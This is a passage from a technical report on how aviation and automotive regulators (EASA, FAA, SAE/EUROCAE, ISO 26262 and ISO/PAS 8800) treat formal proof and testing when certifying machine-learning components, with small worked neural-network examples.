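Training can produce a different network each time, even from nearly the same data. LM-11 addresses this variation. The applicant might replace some of the training examples, add noise, mislabel a few examples or change the random starting weights, and then compare the trained networks. Large differences would mean that the final network's quality depended partly on chance, though the comparison is evidence about the training procedure rather than the network that will fly.

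Under LM-12, the applicant has to verify that the network's output stays steady when the input fluctuates in ways engineers expect in operation, for example because of sensor noise. The verification has to cover "the whole AI/ML constituent ODD", and LM-16 repeats the requirement as a final check.

Taken literally, that is a global property. It has the form "for every input x in the ODD and every disturbance of at most ε, the output changes by at most t". For a small network it can be easy to prove. Consider again the two-input example

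f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

with the unit square as its ODD. Since the output never changes by more than the sum of the changes in the inputs, noise of up to 0.01 on each input can move it by at most 0.02, anywhere in the square. A thousand tests would establish this at a thousand points.

EASA expects more modest evidence than the wording of objective LM-12 suggests. Its guidance describes verification cases spread throughout the ODD, including normal conditions, singular points, and edge and corner cases, where one or several parameters reach their limits. This guidance does not mention formal methods. An applicant could therefore meet LM-12 with well-chosen cases, without checking every input, and "covering" is best read as having a case in every region of the ODD.

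A proof would still fit EASA's wording, which refers to "verification cases" for stability but "test cases" for robustness. In avionics, verification includes analysis as well as testing, so an applicant could argue that a proof over one part of the ODD is a very thorough verification case. The applicant and EASA would have to settle whether that argument is acceptable in a particular project.

### Robustness and local proofs

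LM-13 covers robustness, which means acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for a camera-based component. Applicants should also test inputs from outside the ODD and "adversarial" cases, which don't come from any requirement but might disrupt the component's expected behaviour.

EASA expects formal methods to be a "promising" means of compliance with LM-13, but adds that in the current state of research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". A local evaluation covers only a small region around one input.

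EASA's example of a use for formal methods is finding adversarial test cases, and it mentions tools based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a standard optimisation technique. A ReLU network is linear between the points where its ReLUs switch on or off, and a solver can represent the switching with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. The solver then searches for the input and ReLU settings that push the output furthest in the wrong direction.

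The small network can illustrate this. Suppose that a component raises an alert when f exceeds 0.25, and that an engineer wants to know whether noise could cause a false alert at the point (0.6, 0.5), where f is 0.1. If the noise can shift each input by up to 0.1, the solver has two possibilities to compare:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then f = x₁ − x₂, which reaches 0.3 at (0.7, 0.4).
- If x₁ < x₂, then f = x₂ − x₁, which reaches only 0.1, at (0.5, 0.6).

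The worst value is 0.3, so the network can raise a false alert, and (0.7, 0.4) is an adversarial input. EASA suggests that the developer add such inputs to the data and retrain the network to make it more robust. If the noise is at most 0.05, the same calculation gives a worst value of 0.2, which proves that no false alert can occur around this point.

One tool can both search for faults and prove that a region contains none. EASA's example focuses on the search, which can help an applicant even without certification credit for proof. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, so the applicant doesn't have to trust the solver. When the solver finds no counterexample, the applicant has a proof only if the solver is sound and completed its search.

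Local proofs for LM-13 also cover less than the preceding objective, LM-12, which applies to the whole operational design domain (ODD). The formal methods that EASA has in mind examine one neighbourhood of inputs at a time, and no practical number of neighbourhoods would cover the ODD of a camera network. Small changes to each pixel also represent fog poorly, since fog can alter a whole image at once and by a large amount.

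The "local" label suits camera networks better than networks with a few physical inputs, such as the collision-avoidance network, because the properties of these smaller-input networks can be global. EASA doesn't draw this distinction under LM-13, although it matters to applicants deciding whether a proof is worth attempting.

### After conversion to the aircraft's computer

EASA's strongest statement about formal methods concerns the conversion of a trained network to run on the aircraft's computer. Engineers do this after verifying the network, and may, for example, store its weights in a more compact number format. Under objective IMP-06, the applicant must show that the conversion hasn't adversely altered the model's properties. EASA expects this to require "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)".

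IMP-06 does not seem to require proof. "Necessary" is a much stronger word than "promising", but formal methods are only an example here, and the concept paper's introduction to the same step lists other options, such as running the same test set on both versions and getting the same results.

In any case, the property in question is about the match between two versions of a network. If f is the trained network and g is the converted one, it has the form

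for all x in region X, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ t

where t is the tolerance that the applicant set beforehand. Suppose the conversion of the small network turns the weight on x₁ from 1 into 0.99 in both ReLUs. The outputs of f and g then differ by at most 0.01 · x₁, which is never more than 0.01 on the unit square. Every bound already proved for f carries over to g with 0.01 added. Since f never exceeds 1, g never exceeds 1.01, and the requirement that the output stay below 1.5 survives the conversion.

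This kind of proof is useful because a proof about the trained network means little if the software on the aircraft computes a different function. But like unit proof of the inference code, it can be done equally well for a badly trained network.

Even after proving that the converted model is equivalent to the original, the applicant evaluates it on the test set again and repeats the stability and robustness checks under IMP-09 and IMP-10. Once the converted model is part of the component, EASA considers tests based on the requirements "necessary". It expects applicants to test the component at least on the target computer and within its subsystem, where the interfaces to the sensors and other subsystems should be representative. For the program that executes the network, EASA anticipates the same acceptable means of compliance (AMC) as for ordinary airborne software.

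### No components at levels A and B for now

EASA will initially accept a component based on supervised learning, in which developers train the model on examples with known answers, only if the component contains no items at level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. This excludes the applications for which a proof might be most valuable. EASA explains that it has limited operational experience with its own guidance, and that it does not yet have a means of compliance for some challenging objectives at the highest levels.

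The limit is stricter for unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels. EASA accepts only level D for it, and one of the main reasons it gives is that generalisation bounds are difficult to provide. Applicants also may not lower the assurance level of an item inside a machine-learning component.

EASA makes no exception for an applicant who has a formal proof. It would exclude a small, fully verified network for a level B function just as it would exclude one supported only by test results. EASA says it will revisit the limit as it gains experience. Better formal tools could conceivably contribute to that, but the concept paper does not make them a condition for changing the limit.

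EASA recognizes that some applicants may not be able to satisfy every objective, even for the components it accepts. The part of the framework on safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains when the applicant can't open the "black box" far enough. EASA also adjusts the objectives to the assurance level, and leaves some to the applicant's discretion at certain levels.

### From concept paper to rules

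When EASA wrote Issue 02, it expected its research project on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to refine the guidance on generalisation bounds and robustness, including LM-04, LM-13 and LM-14. MLEAP studied practical methods and tools for generalisation, for complete and representative data, and for robustness. In its conference paper of September 2026, EASA calls these topics central to making AI assurance practicable. The paper lists "robustness testing" among the elements of assurance and doesn't mention formal methods. However, it is a four-page overview for other regulators, so it is weak evidence about what the detailed guidance will contain.

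The rulemaking itself takes place under task RMT.0742. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, names Issue 02 as the basis and divides the work into four parts:

1. a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation
2. general acceptable means of compliance and guidance to go with it
3. changes to the rules of the aviation domains listed in Article 108 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act
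4. changes for other domains, such as aerodromes

Article 108 of the AI Act amends the Basic Regulation so that new aviation rules on safety-related AI must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy and robustness. EASA can therefore write those requirements into its own approval system, and aircraft makers don't have to follow two unconnected sets of rules.

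The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, belongs to the general part of the work. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, its list of consultations, lists the proposal under 10 November 2025 as detailed specifications with associated AMC and guidance. The proposal covers systems that assist or team up with people and use supervised or unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) says it also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

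EASA says in its summary that it expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety and help innovation. It does not mention formal methods or any other verification method there.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second notice will link the general framework to the existing aviation regulations. The terms of reference list the regulations that EASA intends to amend, including the one on initial airworthiness, which governs the approval of new designs. EASA planned the second notice for 2026, and Ryan reported on 10 September of that year that it was still to come. Comments on the first notice had closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its responses.

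Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA opened for comment until 12 August 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. EASA describes it as the last concept paper under its current AI roadmap.

According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, because there are too many possible inputs. The agency aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. The ODD partly takes over the role of tracing, because an applicant who can't link an output to a particular requirement can at least show that it arose within the conditions the component has to handle.

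This position concerns a system's whole behaviour, so it is compatible with an exhaustive proof of one property, such as that an output stays steady under sensor noise. Still, a regulator that considers complete verification impossible is unlikely to make such proofs a general condition of approval.

According to mefby, EASA also proposes in Issue 03 to lower a component's required assurance level by one step if the applicant can demonstrate that the component makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. Issue 02 did not allow any reduction in the assurance level of an item inside a machine-learning component.

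## What do the FAA and the joint SAE–EUROCAE standard ask for?

The FAA has no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives. It agrees the evidence for machine learning separately with each applicant and expects an industry standard to supply more detail later. That standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, was still a draft in late October 2026. Neither the FAA's roadmap nor the published descriptions of the draft contain a general requirement for formal proof. The FAA has already approved a way of showing compliance for one small Collins Aerospace network, and the published account of that case mentions design documents, data and test results but no proof.

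### How the joint standard works

SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have worked together since 2019, with members from industry, universities and regulators. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE presented Draft 7 of the standard to the FAA. Under their plan, the existing standards for whole systems and for conventional software and hardware stay in force, and the new standard covers the machine-learning component in between. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic control.

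*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) and Bezzecchi and colleagues both outline the development process. Put together, their accounts give these steps:

1. Engineers derive the component's requirements, and its own ODD, from those of the system.
2. They use that ODD to specify the data, which they collect and divide into training, validation and test sets.
3. They design, train and optimise the model.
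4. They verify the data sets, the data processing and the trained model against their requirements.
5. They write a description of the model for the teams that will implement it.
6. Those teams turn the description into software or hardware, under DO-178C or its hardware counterpart, DO-254.
7. Engineers integrate the component and check that it still performs as the trained model did.

The committee draws this as a W. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. In the W, the first V covers data and training, and the second covers implementation and integration. EASA also uses the W, and the committee has adopted EASA's term "learning assurance".

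Engineers could use a proof at step 4, but they would need one only if the requirements covered every input. The committee leans toward requirements that allow some error. It told the FAA that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". In other words, engineers decide how much error the system can tolerate and then check that the model stays within that limit.

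Neither the committee's presentation nor Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of the standard mentions formal methods, although Bezzecchi and colleagues list them among the techniques that EASA is exploring. Both accounts are summaries, so the full text may still name formal methods as one way to meet an objective, as EASA's concept paper does. The full text is less likely to require proof of properties for every network, because that would change the cost of every project and a summary for regulators would be unlikely to omit it.

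### Limits of the standard

A developer using the standard first carries out a functional hazard assessment to work out what would happen if each function of the system failed or misbehaved. The severity of those effects determines which objectives apply, as with conventional software, and which documents the developer has to produce.

If the assessment calls for a level above C, the developer cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. EASA applies the same cut-off for now, so the standard will not settle what evidence is needed for the most critical networks either.

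The first issue covers only models that developers train offline by supervised learning and then freeze. It does not cover cybersecurity or human factors. The committee plans to add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

The standard's publication has slipped repeatedly. The committee was working on Draft 5B in December 2023, and SAE Update (2024) reported excellent progress in resolving conflicting views. In June 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. SAE members then submitted about 1,800 comments in a ballot that closed in April 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited outside comments from August to mid-September of that year. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication for June.

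EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. The supporting information and worked use cases are due six months later. After publication, the FAA and EASA would each still have to recognise the standard, as they did with DO-178C. EASA has told the committee it is worried about timing because it wants the standard to support its own rulemaking.

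### The FAA's objection

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model, compared with evaluating the model they deploy.

Two teams could follow the same process with the same data, document every step correctly, and still produce different networks because they started training from different random weights. If one network handled wet runways well and the other misjudged them, the process records would look the same, and only examining the finished networks could reveal the difference.

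Step 4 of the draft does include such an examination, so the dispute is over how much weight each kind of evidence should carry. Process evidence is also needed to interpret test results, which mean little if engineers tuned the model on the test data. Only a record of how they handled the data can rule that out. Aviation already relies heavily on process evidence for conventional software.

A formal proof would fit the FAA's preference because it concerns the finished network, but the agency hasn't asked for one. In meetings with industry, it has instead described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to use these characteristics to write requirements for each system, then show with specific evidence that the deployed system meets them.

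### Six characteristics of a trained model

Bezzecchi and colleagues list the FAA's definitions. The last column below considers what a formal proof could contribute to each.

| Characteristic | The FAA's meaning | What a proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Little, since running the model on the data gives the answer |
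| Behaviour | The outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Limits on the output for every input in a stated range |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in prediction | A worst-case limit, if a correct answer is defined for every input |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Little, since this is a matter of probability |
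| Sensitivity | The change in the output when something disturbs the input | The largest possible change over all inputs, instead of over the tested ones |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid input values | Nothing about the network itself, though a program can check coverage exactly when there are few inputs |

Two of the six are explicitly statistical, and precision is measured on a fixed dataset. The FAA's definition of sensitivity leaves open whether an applicant must find the largest change over the whole ODD or may estimate it from samples. An exhaustive proof could establish the largest change, while ordinary testing is enough for an estimate.

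If an applicant does prove a limit on sensitivity, it can combine that limit with precision and data completeness to bound the error at every input. Take again the small network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

on the unit square, and suppose it has to imitate a slower reference calculation R. The developer compares the two at every point of a grid with a spacing of 0.01. For any input x, let p be the nearest grid point. Then

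|f(x) − R(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(p)| + |f(p) − R(p)| + |R(p) − R(x)|

- The first term depends on the network's sensitivity. For f on this grid, it is at most 0.01, as the earlier grid check showed.
- The second term is the error at a grid point, which the developer has measured. Say it never exceeds 0.02.
- The third term depends on how quickly R changes. If R changes no faster than f, this term is also at most 0.01.

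The network's error therefore never exceeds 0.04, even at untested inputs. If the developer had only estimated the sensitivity from samples, the same sum would be a reasonable guess but would not prove the bound.

This approach has two limits. The grid for two inputs has 10,201 points, but six inputs at the same spacing would need just over a trillion. The third term also fails if the correct answer jumps. For instance, a function that chooses between fixed cruising altitudes may switch because of a tiny change in the aircraft's weight.

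NASA researchers found the same difficulty with classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* that a classifier has to be robust everywhere except at its decision boundaries, where its answer is supposed to change. The property "a small disturbance never changes the answer" is therefore false for any classifier that gives more than one answer over a connected range of inputs. A developer who wants to prove robustness must first specify the regions where it should hold.

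### Evidence agreed case by case

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the FAA's strategy "bottom-up, applications-first", in contrast to the European preference for writing standards before approving products. The FAA wants to gain experience with real, low-criticality projects and then generalise from them. In its roadmap, it argues that AI techniques and their uses are too varied to fix the necessary evidence in advance, and it doubts that a single guideline requiring one type of evidence for all applications would be feasible or appropriate.

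That reasoning counts against requiring proof, or any other single method, in every project, but not against requiring proof in a particular one.

Once the FAA has settled several similar projects through issue papers, it plans to turn the stable parts of those papers into certification position papers, each for one kind of use, and eventually into advisory circulars. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA scheduled the first position papers for early 2026 and gave no date for the circulars. It also proposed that industry write a separate standard for validating some algorithms as black boxes, using only their inputs and outputs.

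The roadmap names three kinds of application to start with. In one, a network replaces equations that are too slow or tedious to solve in flight, as the Collins network does. In the other two, networks interpret images or the aircraft's surroundings.

### The Recommended Cruise Level network

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function uses a compact neural network to suggest the best altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D because it only provides a suggestion and the pilot decides.

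Collins deliberately chose a modest function. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the function offered pilots no new capability and that the purpose was to try out the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

Collins opened the process with a white paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the white paper explained the network's architecture, its intended use and the conditions in its ODD. It also described the training data, how the company had collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings. Test results in the white paper showed that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the advisory function's own criteria.

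The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The agreement applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, the FAA did not lower its demands on the network.

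Bezzecchi and colleagues do not include a formal proof in the evidence. Nor do they connect this approval with the formal method that Collins has separately developed for analysing how well networks generalise. Their account is a summary, so the issue paper may contain further analysis. Still, they were comparing what regulators accept, so they would have had good reason to mention a proof if it had been decisive.

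A proof would have been unusually practical here because the network is small and imitates an existing algorithm. The case suggests that the FAA will accept tests at level D even where a stronger method may be feasible.

The Collins case is a weak precedent for anything more critical. DO-178C requires much less at level D than at higher levels, and a poor altitude suggestion would probably waste fuel long before it endangered anyone. An approved issue paper only establishes how a company may show compliance, so Collins still has to produce the evidence for each product and obtain approval.

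### Formal methods in the FAA's plans

The FAA expects to need new assurance methods for more critical functions. It writes in the roadmap that this may include "establishing criteria for choosing suitable formal methods and testing tools". This is the roadmap's clearest reference to formal methods as part of certification, and it is tentative. The FAA also proposes extensive stress tests of the component, followed by further tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

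The roadmap includes research on "formal/numerical methods" to find out how well they can analyse a model's performance during training and later qualification. The FAA wants performance indicators that engineers can use to assess the complete system, and a yes-or-no answer about one property would provide only a small part of that information. The roadmap's timetable, which set a date of mid-2026 for this research, lists it only as "numerical methods".

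In 2024, the FAA thought focused research might make methods for highly critical learned systems possible in three to five years. Published progress has been slow. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates current verification methods using research that ended in September 2024, and still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

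Agogino and colleagues at NASA proposed a more definite role for formal methods in recommendations written to inform the FAA's guidance. They say the evidence from verification should include the use of formal methods to specify, analyse and check properties. A tool can check whether a set of requirements is free of contradictions, and whether, for any input the environment might supply, some output would satisfy all of them. Formal methods can also be used to verify a model's robustness.

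Agogino and colleagues don't present proof as a substitute for testing. They argue that a model's performance on new inputs "can only be empirically determined", because nobody can completely sample a potentially infinite range of inputs. They also leave open how much evidence is sufficient at each assurance level, so an applicant can't tell from their list when a proof would be necessary.

### Overarching Properties

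The FAA and NASA are also considering a different way to organise evidence, for products that don't fit the existing standards. In place of a long list of objectives, the applicant would argue that the product has three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the product.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what that definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
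- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity replaces the search for extraneous code, which reveals little about a neural network. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. The FAA (2024) told its research advisory committee that it planned to use computational data analytics to help verify these properties.

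The FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate neural network. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing, and the flight management system uses the three estimates to steer. The study comes mainly from GE researchers and does not represent FAA policy.

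The network would suit a formal verifier. Its original developers reduced each camera image to 8 by 16 grey pixels so that they could analyse the network with the verifier Marabou. The 128 pixel values feed into layers of only 16, 8 and 8 neurons. Paul and colleagues reused the network but report no formal verification of it. When they chose this example from four candidates, they gave no weight to the maturity of existing verification evidence, because they were studying the structure of the safety argument and not the evidence needed to support it.

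Their argument consists of premises that the applicant must support, for example that the trained model satisfies its requirements. It does not prescribe any tool or procedure for showing that a premise holds, so an applicant could support Correctness with a proof of robustness or with test results.

They translated the system's requirements into a formal language, which does not prove that the network meets them. One requirement is that the network shall compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, but it specifies no tolerance. A verifier would need an exact statement, such as "within one degree for every image in this set", before it could prove or refute anything.

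For two of the main hazards, Paul and colleagues chose other safeguards. Because distorted images might mislead the network, they require developers to train it on all known, non-adversarial variations of the input. This makes a robust network more likely but doesn't establish that training succeeded. The network might also give a wrong answer for an ordinary image unlike those it was trained on. Paul and colleagues consider this unavoidable and rely on the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

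Comparing three estimates helps only if the networks don't all make the same mistake. The version of the network in the study performed much worse at night, with an average squared error of about 15.7, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. If all three channels used that version, they could make similar errors in the dark, and three estimates that agreed on the wrong position would not trigger the warning. Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple illustration and note that other solutions exist.

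Their argument for Innocuity also depends on engineers having identified every way the component could fail. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove mathematically for systems that operate in the real world. They also leave open how to estimate a network's probability of failure, as engineers already do for sensors. A level A function needs such an estimate to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

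## What do ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask carmakers to show?

Aviation standards mostly set objectives and let the applicant choose the method. The automotive standard ISO 26262 also lists methods by name, including formal verification. This is graded "recommended" at the two highest safety levels, so a carmaker can leave it out if other methods are enough. ISO 26262 was written for ordinary programs, however, and in December 2024 ISO published a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, for AI, including trained models. The requirements that BSI, the British standards body, has reproduced from ISO/PAS 8800 call for tests and a safety argument, but not for proof.

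### How ISO 26262 grades methods

Part 6 of ISO 26262 deals with software. The current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which ISO confirmed in November 2024. It contains tables of methods for the stages of software development, with a grade for each method at each safety level, from ASIL A to the most demanding, ASIL D:

- "++" means highly recommended.
- "+" means recommended.
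- "o" means no recommendation for or against.

AbsInt, a company that sells code-analysis tools, gives the grades for checking a software architecture, apparently from the first edition of 2011:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow analysis (the order in which code runs) | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Data flow analysis (how values move through it) | + | + | ++ | ++ |
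| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |

Formal verification also appears in the table for software units, the small pieces that make up a program. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019), an account of work at Ford, describes it as recommended for showing that software meets its functional requirements. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* notes that the standard's 2018 edition lists formal notations as recommended but not highly recommended.

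The effect of a grade depends on how the table numbers its entries. When entries are numbered 1, 2, 3, every recommended or highly recommended one applies. A developer may replace one with a method from outside the table, but has to explain why the substitute meets the requirement. Entries numbered 1a, 1b, 1c are alternatives. The developer chooses an appropriate combination, should prefer the methods with the higher grade, and has to justify the choice.

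The unit table lists formal verification as one of the alternatives, so a company writing ASIL D software can omit it if the other methods satisfy the requirement. Even a "highly recommended" rating would not make it strictly compulsory. But a company that wants to use proof doesn't have to negotiate a special route, as Airbus did before DO-333, because the method is already on the list.

### Proof of ordinary car software

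NVIDIA has written a development process that uses this option. It resembles Airbus's unit proof, but engineers write the contracts in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada, and use the tool GNATprove. They don't test the requirements that GNATprove proves, and they check the rest with inspection, static analysis and tests.

NVIDIA, a supplier to carmakers, also argues that proof can replace some of the testing needed for structural coverage. If tests miss part of a fully proved subprogram, the company considers the purpose of coverage already achieved there. At ASIL D, engineers can justify leaving code untested only by formally verifying it. This is NVIDIA's own case for compliance, not an assessor's finding.

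The work at Ford covered only features without a safety level. The most serious practical obstacle was that engineers had to restate the requirements precisely before any tool could use them. Almost every tool also had its own input language. Requirements are a much larger obstacle for a trained network, because a precise requirement may not exist.

### Why learned behaviour doesn't fit

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) that about 40% of the 34 unit-level software techniques in the standard's 2011 edition do not apply to machine learning at all. One example is the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in learned weights.

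The more basic mismatch is that ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification, but nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian. A training set is no substitute because it covers only some of the possible inputs. The lack of a specification is also a problem in aviation.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how many of the standard's methods survive this problem and a related one, that people can't interpret the model. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones:

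| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has both problems. Engineers can still use formal verification, but Salay and Czarnecki point out that it requires at least a partial specification.

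Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. If the component estimates heights, an engineer could ask a verifier to prove that it never reports a taller pedestrian for any image the camera can produce. Because this property applies to every image, it doesn't depend on a definition of "pedestrian". But a line of ordinary code that discards taller detections, which Salay and colleagues also suggest, would give the same guarantee and be far easier to verify than the network. Neither approach would find a pedestrian the network had missed.

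Like development assurance in aviation, ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development and does not easily accommodate an error rate. Because developers have to demonstrate the specified functionality, Salay and Czarnecki conclude that every failure on the test set is serious at every ASIL. Even good trained models typically fail on some test examples.

### Hazards without any fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by a system's malfunctions and explicitly excludes the system's nominal performance. For example, it does not cover the risk that a car may hit a pedestrian hidden by low sun while its camera and software are working as designed.

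ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases, where hazards come from the limits of sensors and algorithms, including learned ones, or from foreseeable misuse. For a camera network, these are often the more important hazards. A proof that software matches its design does not protect against them if the design is inadequate.

While ISO was still drafting the document, Salay and Czarnecki observed that it dealt with performance limits through hazard analysis, vehicle tests and field tests, but set no requirements for developing the software itself. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) lists some of the methods that the first published version recommended, including analysing the events that trigger a failure, the known limitations of sensors, and boundary values (inputs at the edge of a permitted range).

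### ISO/PAS 8800 and the assurance argument

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both standards for AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can produce faster than a full standard. It concentrates on machine learning, but ISO says it does not go into detail about particular techniques such as deep neural networks.

Carmakers still have to follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and conventional design errors. The design errors include mistakes in the program that runs the network, and a company could verify that program with a process like NVIDIA's. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for when the hardware and code work but the model gives a bad answer.

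ISO/PAS 8800 covers some functions that fall outside ISO 21448. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI component that estimates a battery's remaining charge. It leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. Such an estimator typically uses a few measurements, such as voltage, current and temperature. Engineers could therefore state a global property, for instance that a small error in the measured voltage never moves the estimate by more than two percentage points.

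Like the FAA, ISO considers the uses of AI too varied for one set of detailed requirements to suit every project. It also says the technology is changing too quickly. It therefore asks each project for its own assurance argument, a structured case that links safety claims to evidence. The American standard UL 4600 takes a similar approach.

### From missed stop signs to requirements on a network

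Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers start from the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers assigned to the AI system. They define the system's input space and refine the requirements until developers can use them. Each refined requirement must trace back to an assigned one, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should also draw on weaknesses they discover in operation.

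The developers must tell the vehicle's designers if the AI system meets a requirement only in part of its input space. A verifier would be well suited to this on a network with few inputs, because it could divide the input space into regions where it has proved the property, regions where it has found counterexamples and regions it could not decide.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that this assumption does not hold for level 3 systems, which drive the car under some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Without such targets, neither a test result nor a proof can show that the component is safe enough.

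Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI. A self-driving vehicle uses a camera and a neural network to find traffic signs. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers turn this analysis into three safety requirements (SR), and then into two requirements for the machine-learning component (MLR):

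| Requirement | Content | Could a verifier be asked to prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs in the correct place in 95% of frames that have one within 80 metres | No, because it limits a frequency |
| SR2 | Avoid false detections, with a 99% threshold per frame | Depends on what the threshold means |
| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position | It has the right form, but no one can define the set of all stop-sign images |
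| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 | No, because it is a score over a set of images |
| MLR2 | Satisfy MLR1 across stated ranges of weather, lighting, obscuration and damage | Not as written, but narrower local properties exist |

A network can satisfy SR1 and still miss some signs entirely. Suppose the vehicle passes 100 stop signs and each appears in 100 frames. If the network detects 95 signs in every frame and never detects the other five, it has succeeded in 95% of the frames. The decision software can combine several frames to correct scattered errors, but it cannot recover a sign that the network misses every time. Engineers would need to check that the errors are not concentrated on particular signs.

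A human reader can guess what SR2 intends, but its wording is too ambiguous for formal verification. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames, which is another frequency requirement, or that it must never report a nonexistent sign with more than 99% confidence. The second reading has the form of a property that must hold for every input, although engineers would still have to define which images contain no stop sign.

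Mean average precision is a single score that reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well it places them. Engineers measure placement by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

This ratio is hard to convert into the 1.2 metres of SR3. If a predicted box has the right centre but is 10% too small in each direction, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the vehicle estimated distance from the size of the box, it would put a sign 80 metres away at almost 89 metres, far outside the permitted error. Hawkins therefore requires engineers to calculate distances from the images and justify the threshold of 0.90, because a model could otherwise pass MLR1 and still violate SR3.

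### Requirements on the data

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a planned life cycle for the data, with safety analyses to find gaps that could lead the model to violate a safety requirement. Engineers must set requirements that prevent these gaps or reduce their effect, and trace them to the safety requirements. Hawkins gives five examples:

- The images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera.
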